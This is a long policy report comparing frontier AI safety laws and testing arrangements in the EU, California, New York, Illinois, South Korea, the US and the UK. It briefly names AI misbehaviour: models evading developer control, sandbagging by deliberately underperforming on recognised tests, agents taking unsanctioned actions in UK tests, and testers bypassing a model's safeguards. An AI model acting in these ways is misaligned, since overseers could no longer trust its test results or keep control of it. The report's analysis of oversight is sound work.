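The bottom row describes a "mixture of experts", a common design in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. For this design, the formula uses the number of active parameters rather than the total. One company can therefore use twenty times as much compute as another, even if both announce trillion-parameter models.

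The formula also leaves out later training, which the laws count. The 400-billion-parameter model would need another 6.4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning or other training to reach California's threshold. That is nearly double the compute used in its original run, but a developer that keeps improving a model for long enough could reach the threshold without adding parameters.

### The harms that count

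The three US state laws concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

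- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Besides publicly accessible information, the definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of the model and other software if the model didn't materially contribute. Under New York's text, a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage. Otherwise, a drop in share prices could raise the damage from a modest accident to a billion dollars.

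Each element narrows the definition. If a model ran a thousand unrelated frauds without supervision and stole $2 million in each, the losses would total $2 billion, but probably not from a single incident. If it helped someone make a nerve agent that killed 20 people and injured nobody else, the deaths would fall short of the threshold. A developer might still have to treat the model's ability to help make such a weapon as a catastrophic risk, because the definition covers harm that could foreseeably happen, and the same nerve agent could have killed 200 people.

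The EU's broader definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar figure. A model that manipulated millions of voters without injuring anyone or damaging property could pose a systemic risk in the EU, but not a catastrophic risk in California. METR makes the same contrast between the state laws and the EU's Code of Practice, whose four specified risks include harmful manipulation. The Code's cyber offence category also covers attacks that a human directs, while California's cyberattack provision does not.

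CSIS concludes that EU law covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current US state law. This is right about scope, but the EU's broad term "significant impact" leaves plenty of room for argument about how serious a risk must be. The figures in the US state laws look more precise, but developers still have to judge whether an event that has never happened is foreseeable.

South Korea's condition is closer to the EU's, because it refers to fundamental rights and sets no minimum number of casualties. BSA points out that rights under the Korean constitution include privacy, free expression and the choice of an occupation. But the effects must be both broad and serious, so a wrongful decision about one person would not be enough.

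### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover such models from the start of training, whether or not they have customers. Their definitions of catastrophic risk include risk from development and use as well as release, and the developer's safety framework must address internal use, including the possibility that a model gets around the company's oversight.

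The EU's coverage of unreleased models is weaker. Article 3(63) of the AI Act, as METR quotes it, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". METR reads the Act as binding companies that train a model that "is or will be deployed in the EU". On that reading, the Act covers a model before its release, but only if the developer intends to release it in Europe. Recital 97 could support broader coverage, because it states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it then repeats the exception for research. A company would have trouble claiming that exception for an unreleased model that runs its customer service, but a much easier time claiming it for one used to develop its next model.

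South Korea's Act regulates businesses that develop and provide AI, or that use it in their products and services, so it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases.

None of the three state laws mentions AI that automates AI research. A large developer in California must still manage catastrophic risk from using such a model internally, but only if the work could lead to mass casualties or enormous losses in one of the ways the law lists. The most likely of these is the model evading control. Faster research is not itself a harm under the definition, even if it produces more dangerous models every few months. The December 2025 version of New York's law came closer to covering it by requiring testing for models that could help create other frontier models.

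The EU addresses automated AI research more explicitly. Recital 110 refers to training other models, and the Code of Practice includes the ability to automate AI research among the model capabilities that signatories should consider as sources of systemic risk. But the people most likely to use a model this way work inside the company that built it, where the research exception is strongest, so the EU rules may exempt that use. The US state laws cover internal use but don't mention automated research. South Korea's conditions don't mention it either, so a company would have to connect it to people's lives, safety and rights.

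### Is compute a good stand-in for danger?

Schwab and colleagues sort legal definitions by how they bring AI systems into scope, and classify a compute threshold as "capability-based". But the Washington think tank ITIF argued in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that compute doesn't reliably predict risk, and that South Korea should drop it as a criterion. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, S.B. 1047, he warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

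Training methods keep improving, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. If a model needs 10^26 operations to become useful to a bioweapon maker today, a later one may need only a tenth of that, and it would fall below the compute threshold while being just as dangerous. As chips get cheaper, more companies will also exceed the threshold with models that are well behind the frontier.

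Distillation makes training compute a worse measure of which models a law should cover. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the compute total, so the compute used to generate the large model's outputs may count, but it does not mention the compute used to train that model. New York's legislators tried to cover distilled models by name, then removed the reference. CSIS suggests that they probably included it because of DeepSeek's inexpensive R1 model. It thinks they had good reason to remove it, because a rule about distillation would miss small, powerful models made in other ways.

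What a model can do also depends on how much compute it uses when it runs. A model may fail to find a software flaw in ten seconds but succeed with ten hours, a set of tools and a hundred copies working in parallel. None of this changes the model's legal status, because all the thresholds measure training.

The case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. Developers know before training whether a model will exceed the threshold, whereas capability tests come later and can miss dangerous capabilities. A university laboratory or start-up can also establish in a few minutes that the law doesn't apply to it. California's legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

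A threshold determines which developers must check their models for danger, not which models are dangerous. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork and testing, but if a dangerous model stays below it, perhaps nobody has a legal duty to check. The objections about efficiency and distillation are therefore more serious than the objection that large models are often harmless.

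ITIF proposes instead that South Korea's AI safety institute test models after release and publish its findings. This would catch some small but dangerous models, but only once people were using them, and it would not cover models that companies keep internal. South Korea could combine the two approaches by having the institute test released models and requiring developers above a compute threshold to assess theirs before release.

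Legislators can also let officials add particular models to the law's scope. The EU did this with Annex XIII, and the Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold through secondary legislation. An earlier draft of S.B. 53 had a much weaker provision, which legislators dropped from the final law. If California's attorney general had found that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office would have had to send the legislature a proposal, but those developers would have stayed outside the "large developer" category until legislators acted.

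By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell before training whether the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The legislature then has to pass any change. New York will also receive recommendations in annual reports from 2028, and Illinois from 2029.

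South Korea sets its compute threshold of 10^26 in a decree, so the government can change it without a vote in parliament. According to BSA, a working group that the ministry launched in March 2026 is expected to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion. For now, the additional conditions can only remove models from the law's scope, so a dangerous model below the threshold isn't covered.

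Designation deals with the main weakness of a compute threshold, but it depends on somebody noticing the model. The developer of a model below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, and may never have tested for the ability that would justify designation. The evidence would have to come from the scientific panel, outside researchers or an incident. If people can already download the model by then, designation can impose duties on its provider but can't retrieve copies that have been downloaded.

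## Checking whether developers must assess and test their models

A developer can publish a safety policy without testing its models for dangerous capabilities. A law can require a developer to have such a policy, publish it, test its models, or meet a safety standard, and it can impose any of these duties without the others. Outsiders can learn a company's intentions from its published policy, but they need test results to judge what its models can do. A bad result is unlawful only if the law sets a safety standard.

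| Law or code | Have a policy | Publish it | Test | Meet a standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not mentioned | No | Yes, including adversarial testing | Testing must reflect the state of the art; no limit on what a model may be able to do |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Yes | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Yes, usually with outside evaluators too | Risks must be "acceptable" under the developer's own criteria |
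| California | Yes | Yes | Indirectly; the developer chooses the method | The developer's own policy |
| New York, from 2027 | Yes, in more detail | Yes | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Yes | Yes | As in California, plus a yearly audit of compliance | As in California |
| South Korea | A risk-management system | No | Must assess risks; the Act sets no method | None |

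### What Article 55 requires

Among the binding laws in the table, only the EU AI Act expressly requires developers to test their models. The requirement is in *Article 55*, part of an online copy of the Act maintained by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Under paragraph 1(a), the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and must carry out and document adversarial testing. A company that only read the scientific literature and interviewed its engineers would break this rule, whatever it concluded about the model.

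Paragraph 1(b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. Testing is only part of assessing a risk. If a test shows that a model answers hard questions about viruses as well as a specialist does, the provider still has to consider who will have access to the model, whether those people could get the same help elsewhere, and how long its safeguards would hold up against someone determined to get past them.

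The article doesn't specify which tests to run or who should run them. Recital 114 suggests that providers should evaluate a model, particularly before its first release, using either their own staff or outsiders. CSIS explains that legislators kept the duties broad because generative AI was new, and left the details to a code of practice.

### The Code's procedure, from first tests to release

The details are in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces that part of the Code of Practice. A company that signs it starts by writing a framework that explains how it will assess and limit systemic risks. The framework must be ready within four weeks of the company notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. During development, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of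 training. Before release, it has to complete a full assessment:

1. Identify the systemic risks that the model could pose.
2. Analyse each risk, using tests and other evidence.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and go back to the first step.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is very good at biology. The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks, including biological weapons, so these are already on the company's list. The company must also look for other risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk on the list, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one, a biology graduate with little laboratory experience might use the model to grow a pathogen.

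The company then gathers evidence from outside the model, such as past incidents and expert interviews, and uses it to design the tests. The Code suggests a human uplift study as one method. For example, the company could ask 40 volunteers to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that poses similar difficulties, half with the model's help and half with only a search engine. The company must also test the model in an open-ended way, looking for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Neither the US state laws nor South Korea's Act has an equivalent instruction to look for abilities that nobody predicted.

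A careless test can make a dangerous model look safe. The model may refuse to answer a question that it could answer with its safeguards removed, or it may do badly because the testers gave it too little time or no tools. Signatories to the Code must therefore be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks.

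Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if its model is no more capable or risky than a "safe reference model" that it knows well. The reference can be a model released before the Code came out in July 2025, even if it never went through this procedure, as long as the company has no reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A company is also exempt if it searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

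If the company goes ahead, it sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. The report also includes the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see more than the company's own summary. It is due by the day of release, but a company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version first. Officials may therefore not see the full evidence until the model has been released.

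After release, the company must monitor how the model behaves in use and give a reasonable number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company promises not to sue evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

### What a developer that has not signed must show

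The Code is voluntary. Its opening section, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so the Commission could find that a signatory followed every step and still breached Article 55. A harmonised standard, a technical standard that the Commission requests from Europe's standards bodies, would offer more protection, because a company that followed it would be legally presumed to comply.

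Signing the Code does benefit a company. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. It may also count their commitments in their favour when it sets fines, as PYMNTS, a business news site, reported.

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation, but it still has to comply with the Act (Euronews, 2025).

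Under Article 55(2), a provider in Meta's position must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Act doesn't define "adequate". The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code, so a company that rejects the Code may still have to explain how its own approach compares with each of the Code's measures. But it isn't bound by the Code's methods. It could, for example, do all its testing in-house if it could persuade the Commission that the results were just as reliable.

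Providers have more time to bring older models into compliance. The European Commission gives them until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

### Frameworks and release reports in California and New York

California's S.B. 53 requires large frontier developers to publish two documents. The first is a framework, which the developer must follow and review every year. It covers how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its models from theft and uses outside experts. The second is a report, due whenever the developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) notes that a system card or model card, the technical description that many developers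 already publish with a model, can serve as this report.

The law requires the framework to describe how the developer *approaches* each subject. For dangerous capabilities, the developer must explain how it sets and applies thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the thresholds itself, and no official has to approve them.

METR argues that California requires developers to assess risks, because they could not otherwise summarise the assessments and their results. This is a sensible reading, but an assessment doesn't have to include testing the model. A company could probably comply by having a panel of employees discuss each model's risks and publishing a summary, if its framework provides for such a panel. Article 55 of the EU AI Act would also require the company to try to make the model misbehave.

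The framework can also create a duty to test. As METR points out, a developer's commitments in its framework are legally binding, and it faces a fine if it breaks them. A company that promises an uplift study before every release must therefore carry one out each time, but a promise of "appropriate evaluations" requires much less. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, although a company that wants to reassure customers or investors has a reason to be specific.

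A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. It could drop a difficult test shortly before a release and explain why a few weeks later, although the state could argue that the earlier published version remained binding until then.

In New York, the RAISE Act requires the same two documents from 1 January 2027, but METR finds that the framework must be more detailed than in California. This makes it a little harder for developers to satisfy the law with general language. The Act no longer includes the testing procedure that was in the December 2025 version.

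### How audit clauses entered and left the bills

"Third-party review" can mean two different jobs. An outside evaluator tests the model and might find that it can help to make a nerve agent. An auditor checks whether the company has done what the law and its own policy require. The auditor might find that the company forgot to run the nerve agent test, or that it ran the test properly and described the result honestly, even if the result was alarming.

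California's S.B. 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits. S.B. 53 did not include an audit requirement at first. In June 2025, the expert group that Governor Newsom set up after the veto published a report proposing third-party evaluations. CSIS reports that legislators added an audit requirement to the bill in July but removed it before the final text reached the governor. Developers now only have to disclose whether and how they used outside evaluators, so a company that used none can comply by saying so.

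New York's bill originally included a compulsory audit clause, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition, before the governor signed the bill. CSIS concludes from the two cases that such obligations are fragile when industry opposes them. Illinois legislators, however, kept the audit requirement, while using what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template as the other two states.

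### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act, which contains the duties on frameworks and release reports. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must be competent to do the work, including through experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety.

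The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then writes a report that says whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. Once the report arrives, the developer has 30 days to make public a redacted version and a summary.

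State officials may not see much more than the public. The developer sends them the redacted copy of the audit report, and can still redact trade secrets and sensitive security information if they ask for access to the report itself. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to have some, but the law doesn't give officials a clear right to demand them.

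METR describes this as a procedural audit. The auditor checks that the developer wrote its framework, followed it and published the required reports, but the Act doesn't direct the auditor to judge whether the models are safe. A company could therefore receive a clean report by following a weak framework. The audit is more useful for catching a company that does less than it promised. An unfavourable report doesn't by itself stop the company from offering its models, but it would give the attorney general good evidence for a case.

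The duty to publish release reports has no separate start date, so it applies from 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. In these reports, large developers must summarise assessments made under a framework, but Illinois doesn't require them to have one until 2028. During 2027, most will probably use the framework they wrote for California.

### South Korea's Article 32

English-language summaries of South Korea's AI Framework Act differ on which articles contain the safety duties. In the statute, the duties for systems above the compute threshold are in Article 32. Article 34, which also requires risk management, applies to high-impact AI, such as systems that screen loan applications. Article 35 only calls on companies to try to assess how high-impact AI affects people's rights. A frontier model used for loan screening could fall under all three.

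Article 32 has three paragraphs:

- Under paragraph 1, the company must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and set up a risk-management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents.
- Under paragraph 2, it must submit the results to the science ministry.
- Under paragraph 3, the ministry must issue a notice that specifies how companies should do all this.

The Korean word for "assess", *pyeongga*, can refer to a test or to a review on paper. Article 32 doesn't mention adversarial testing or outside evaluators, and it doesn't require companies to publish anything.

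Much therefore depends on the ministry's notice, but the version it put out for consultation in 2026 was a non-binding draft. Until a final notice is in force, each company has to decide for itself what counts as an adequate assessment, and the ministry has no detailed rule to enforce.

### What counts as failing

None of these laws sets a test result that a model must not exceed. The EU's Code comes closest, because signatories must define measurable risk tiers, based on the model's capabilities, for each of the four listed risks. At least one tier must be a level that the model has not reached. Signatories also need a safety margin in case their tests missed something or their safeguards fail.

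Suppose that 12 of the 20 volunteers with the model succeed in the uplift study, compared with 6 of the 20 without it. One company might have set a tier at "doubles a novice's chance of success", which this model would reach, while another might have set it at "at least 80 percent of novices succeed", which the model would miss because only 60 percent did. Both companies could comply with the Code if they gave good reasons for their tiers. With groups this small, the difference could also be partly luck, and the Code mentions large enough samples as one sign of a sound test.

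When a model reaches a tier, the company has to apply the safeguards it planned for that tier, then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has committed itself not to proceed. The AI Office can question the company's reasoning, but it has no official figure to compare with the company's.

The binding text of the EU AI Act is vaguer still. A provider that found a serious risk and did nothing would clearly breach the duty to mitigate in Article 55(1)(b), but the Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. Under the US state acts, a large developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework or misleads people about the risks. A developer whose model can help with a biological weapon may have broken no rule in these acts if it followed its framework and described the result honestly. New York's original ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable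 risk of critical harm" would have applied to the danger itself.

### When developers must test again

Because a model can do more with better tools and more running time, it can become more dangerous after release without any further training.

The Code requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Examples include giving the model access to additional tools and more computing power at the time of use. If the company is making the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version to customers. Serious incidents and near misses can also trigger an update, even if they involved a similar model from another company. So can a better testing method that casts doubt on old results.

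Companies must update their reports on the most capable models at least every six months. A company can skip an update if the model's behaviour and abilities have not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than a safe reference model. The first exemption is a little circular, since a company may need to run new tests to know that no new ability has emerged.

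The state laws require a new report for a "substantially modified" model. Each developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so each sets its own threshold. One company might count the addition of new tools, while another might count only further training. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but they can propose another reasonable schedule.

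In South Korea, the duty applies throughout the system's life, so in principle it covers abilities that emerge after release. However, the Act sets no schedule for reassessment and lists no events that require it.

### The dispute over self-assessment

Developers know their own models best. They know what data went into training, can test a model during development, and have the computing power to repeat an experiment many times. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, explains that California's law relies on companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and on government to verify their claims.

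But people who know a model well don't necessarily know much about weapons. An AI company may employ only a few specialists in pathogens, and some knowledge about nuclear weapons is secret. Outsiders can learn what they need about the model if the law gives them access. In a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62 and 87 percent of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent assessment before release would reduce risk, and 98 percent thought it technically feasible. These are opinions from before the Code existed, so they can't show how well outside assessment works in practice.

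The speed of change is another reason to leave the methods to developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a Washington think tank, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A test that legislators wrote into a statute in 2024 might be far too easy for the models of 2026, and companies would still have to run it. This is a strong argument against naming particular tests in a statute, but a weaker one against requiring tests at all, because legislators can tell companies to use the best available methods, as the EU did with the words "state of the art". But the leading developers largely decide what the state of the art is.

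Critics of self-assessment worry most about conflicts of interest. An employee who finds a serious danger may delay a product on which the company has spent billions. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped draft the Code, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". CSIS also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The index came out before California's law took effect, so it shows what companies did when no US state required them to report anything.

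Defenders of self-assessment can answer that a company has its own reasons to avoid a catastrophe, that all three state laws punish false statements, and that California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. These safeguards work best against outright lies and do much less about an honest test that was too easy, because its designers may sincerely believe the result.

Industry representatives also objected that the Code's rule on outside evaluators went beyond the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act doesn't mention outside evaluators, but a company that dislikes the rule can decline to sign the Code and show the Commission that its own tests are good enough.

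Auditors also have conflicts of interest. Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year has a reason not to be too harsh. Having the state choose the auditor would reduce this problem, but the state would need to find enough qualified firms. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that the 2028 start date left roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

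The lack of a pass mark is harder to fix. Without one, a company can test carefully, report honestly and still release a model that most experts would consider too dangerous. The best argument for not having one is that nobody yet knows where to set it. A mark that is too strict would block useful models, and one that is too lenient would give dangerous models official approval. Singer and colleagues present S.B. 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to stricter rules.

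That plan depends on evidence that officials can compare. If one company measures how often novices succeed and another asks its model multiple-choice questions about viruses, officials can't tell from the reports which model is more dangerous. Legislators could require a few common tests, which an agency would update as models improve, and set the pass mark later. None of the laws in the table does this, although Article 55's reference to "standardised protocols" gives the EU a basis for it.

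## Telling government testing by agreement from a legal duty

Government specialists in the United States and the United Kingdom also test frontier models, often before release and sometimes with the safeguards removed. No US federal law or British statute makes developers hand over their models for this testing. The testers also cannot stop a release, whereas a new medicine needs official approval.

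Three questions separate testing by agreement from a legal duty:

1. Can the developer decline?
2. Can the tester delay a release?
3. Must anyone publish the result or act on it?

| Testing arrangement | Can the developer decline? | Can the tester delay a release? | Must anyone publish or act on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, agreements with CAISI | Yes | No | No |
| US, June 2026 order | Yes | No | No |
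| UK, AI Security Institute | Yes | No | No |
| Japan, procurement guideline | Yes, by not selling to ministries | No, but a ministry can refuse to buy | Only as the contract provides |
| Canada, Singapore and India | Yes | No | No |
| EU, Article 92 of the AI Act | No | Not under Article 92 itself | The Commission can require the provider to reduce a serious risk |

The table includes the EU for comparison. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance with the Act when the provider's documents aren't enough to determine it. The Office can ask for access to the model and its source code, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

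Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU had a binding evaluation duty for model developers in July 2026. They count risk assessment, which South Korea requires, separately from evaluation. Almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on what it found.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. By November 2026 its name had changed again to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

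Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with reduced or no safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A nuclear weapons specialist can therefore check the model's answers against facts that most of the developer's employees aren't cleared to see.

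NIST describes the results as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". Its announcement includes no minimum testing period, pass mark or penalty. A company that declines to sign breaks no law, though it loses the specialists' help and perhaps some goodwill in Washington. If CAISI finds a serious problem, it can tell the developer, who decides what to do.

CAISI is also small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST is now acting director.

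Officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics told ABC News that this could politicise the findings, while others hoped it would bring the centre more influence and money.

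The centre still publishes guidance. In November it released a draft on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. Better methods could improve everyone's tests, but the public still needs test results to know what a particular model can do.

### From Mythos to the June 2026 order

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to an early-access programme called Project Glasswing, which meant a private company was choosing who could use it. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, responded that the administration was considering an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", as quoted by CSIS.

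One early draft of Trump's AI executive order would have made government review of frontier models mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. That would have been close to a licensing system. A draft from May would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump postponed the order, then on 2 June signed a version that made review voluntary and limited access to 30 days.

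The leading developers had their own reasons to cooperate. They wanted to get the new tools to the people who defend computer systems and hoped to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

### What a company agrees to under the order

The text of Executive Order 14409 is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 sets up this process:

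1. Federal agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, it is a "covered frontier model", and the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
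4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

This threshold depends on what a model can do rather than on training compute, so it could cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which the US state laws would miss. But because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't tell which models meet it.

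Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which may be much earlier than public release. News reports often describe them as coming before public release instead. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the order's wording.

The order requires rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property for the government's access. It doesn't specify whether testers get a version without safeguards, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or the developer's own test results. A company and the government would have to settle these points between themselves or in the separate framework the order called for.

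The order covers only cyber capabilities. It includes no process for finding out whether a model can evade human control or help with a biological weapon, though CAISI's own agreements can cover these dangers. The order gives CAISI no role by name, but it requires the agencies to consult the director of NIST.

A developer that refuses faces no penalty under the order, and section 3(c) rules out using that section to create a mandatory licence. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, said more broadly in a statement quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* that "no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong."

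The government has other ways to pressure a company. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A developer might reasonably conclude that cooperating with tests is safer than refusing, even though the order doesn't require it to cooperate.

### The unpublished August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Courtney Rozen, Reuters, 2026) reports that the tests measure how well a model can hack, but that an official gave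 no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results.

Only participating companies will receive the details of the testing framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the measurement process but not the framework. The administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

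The order that called for the framework makes participation voluntary, so we can tell without seeing the framework that it doesn't create a legal duty. It might contain strict terms for companies that join, but a company can avoid those by staying out.

In September, six companies also signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, promising internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Under deadlines the White House published on 3 December, each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027.

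Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The companies will hire them directly, so the commitment doesn't give government testers any more access.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its staff test whether models can help with chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously in ways that people might not be able to control. They also try to break models' safeguards. Their methods include expert-written questions, simulated computer networks for models to attack, and long tasks for models to complete as agents.

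Britain's AI Security Institute gets access to models through agreements with developers. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, leading companies accepted in principle that governments should test models before release. The British government has since signed memoranda with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, but these do not create a legal duty to submit every model. No statute allows the institute to demand a model, delay a release or fine a developer.

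In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Both found that they could routinely get around the safeguards on the version they tested. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their joint report in November. Other models at the time had similar weaknesses, so the finding wasn't necessarily a reason to hold this one back. If the institutes had thought it was, they could only have tried to persuade Anthropic not to release it.

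The institute can publish what it finds, as it did in July 2026 with its account of agents taking unsanctioned action during tests. Publication can embarrass a developer or persuade legislators to act, but the institute has no legal duty to publish and must respect the confidentiality terms it has accepted.

### Japan, Canada, Singapore and India

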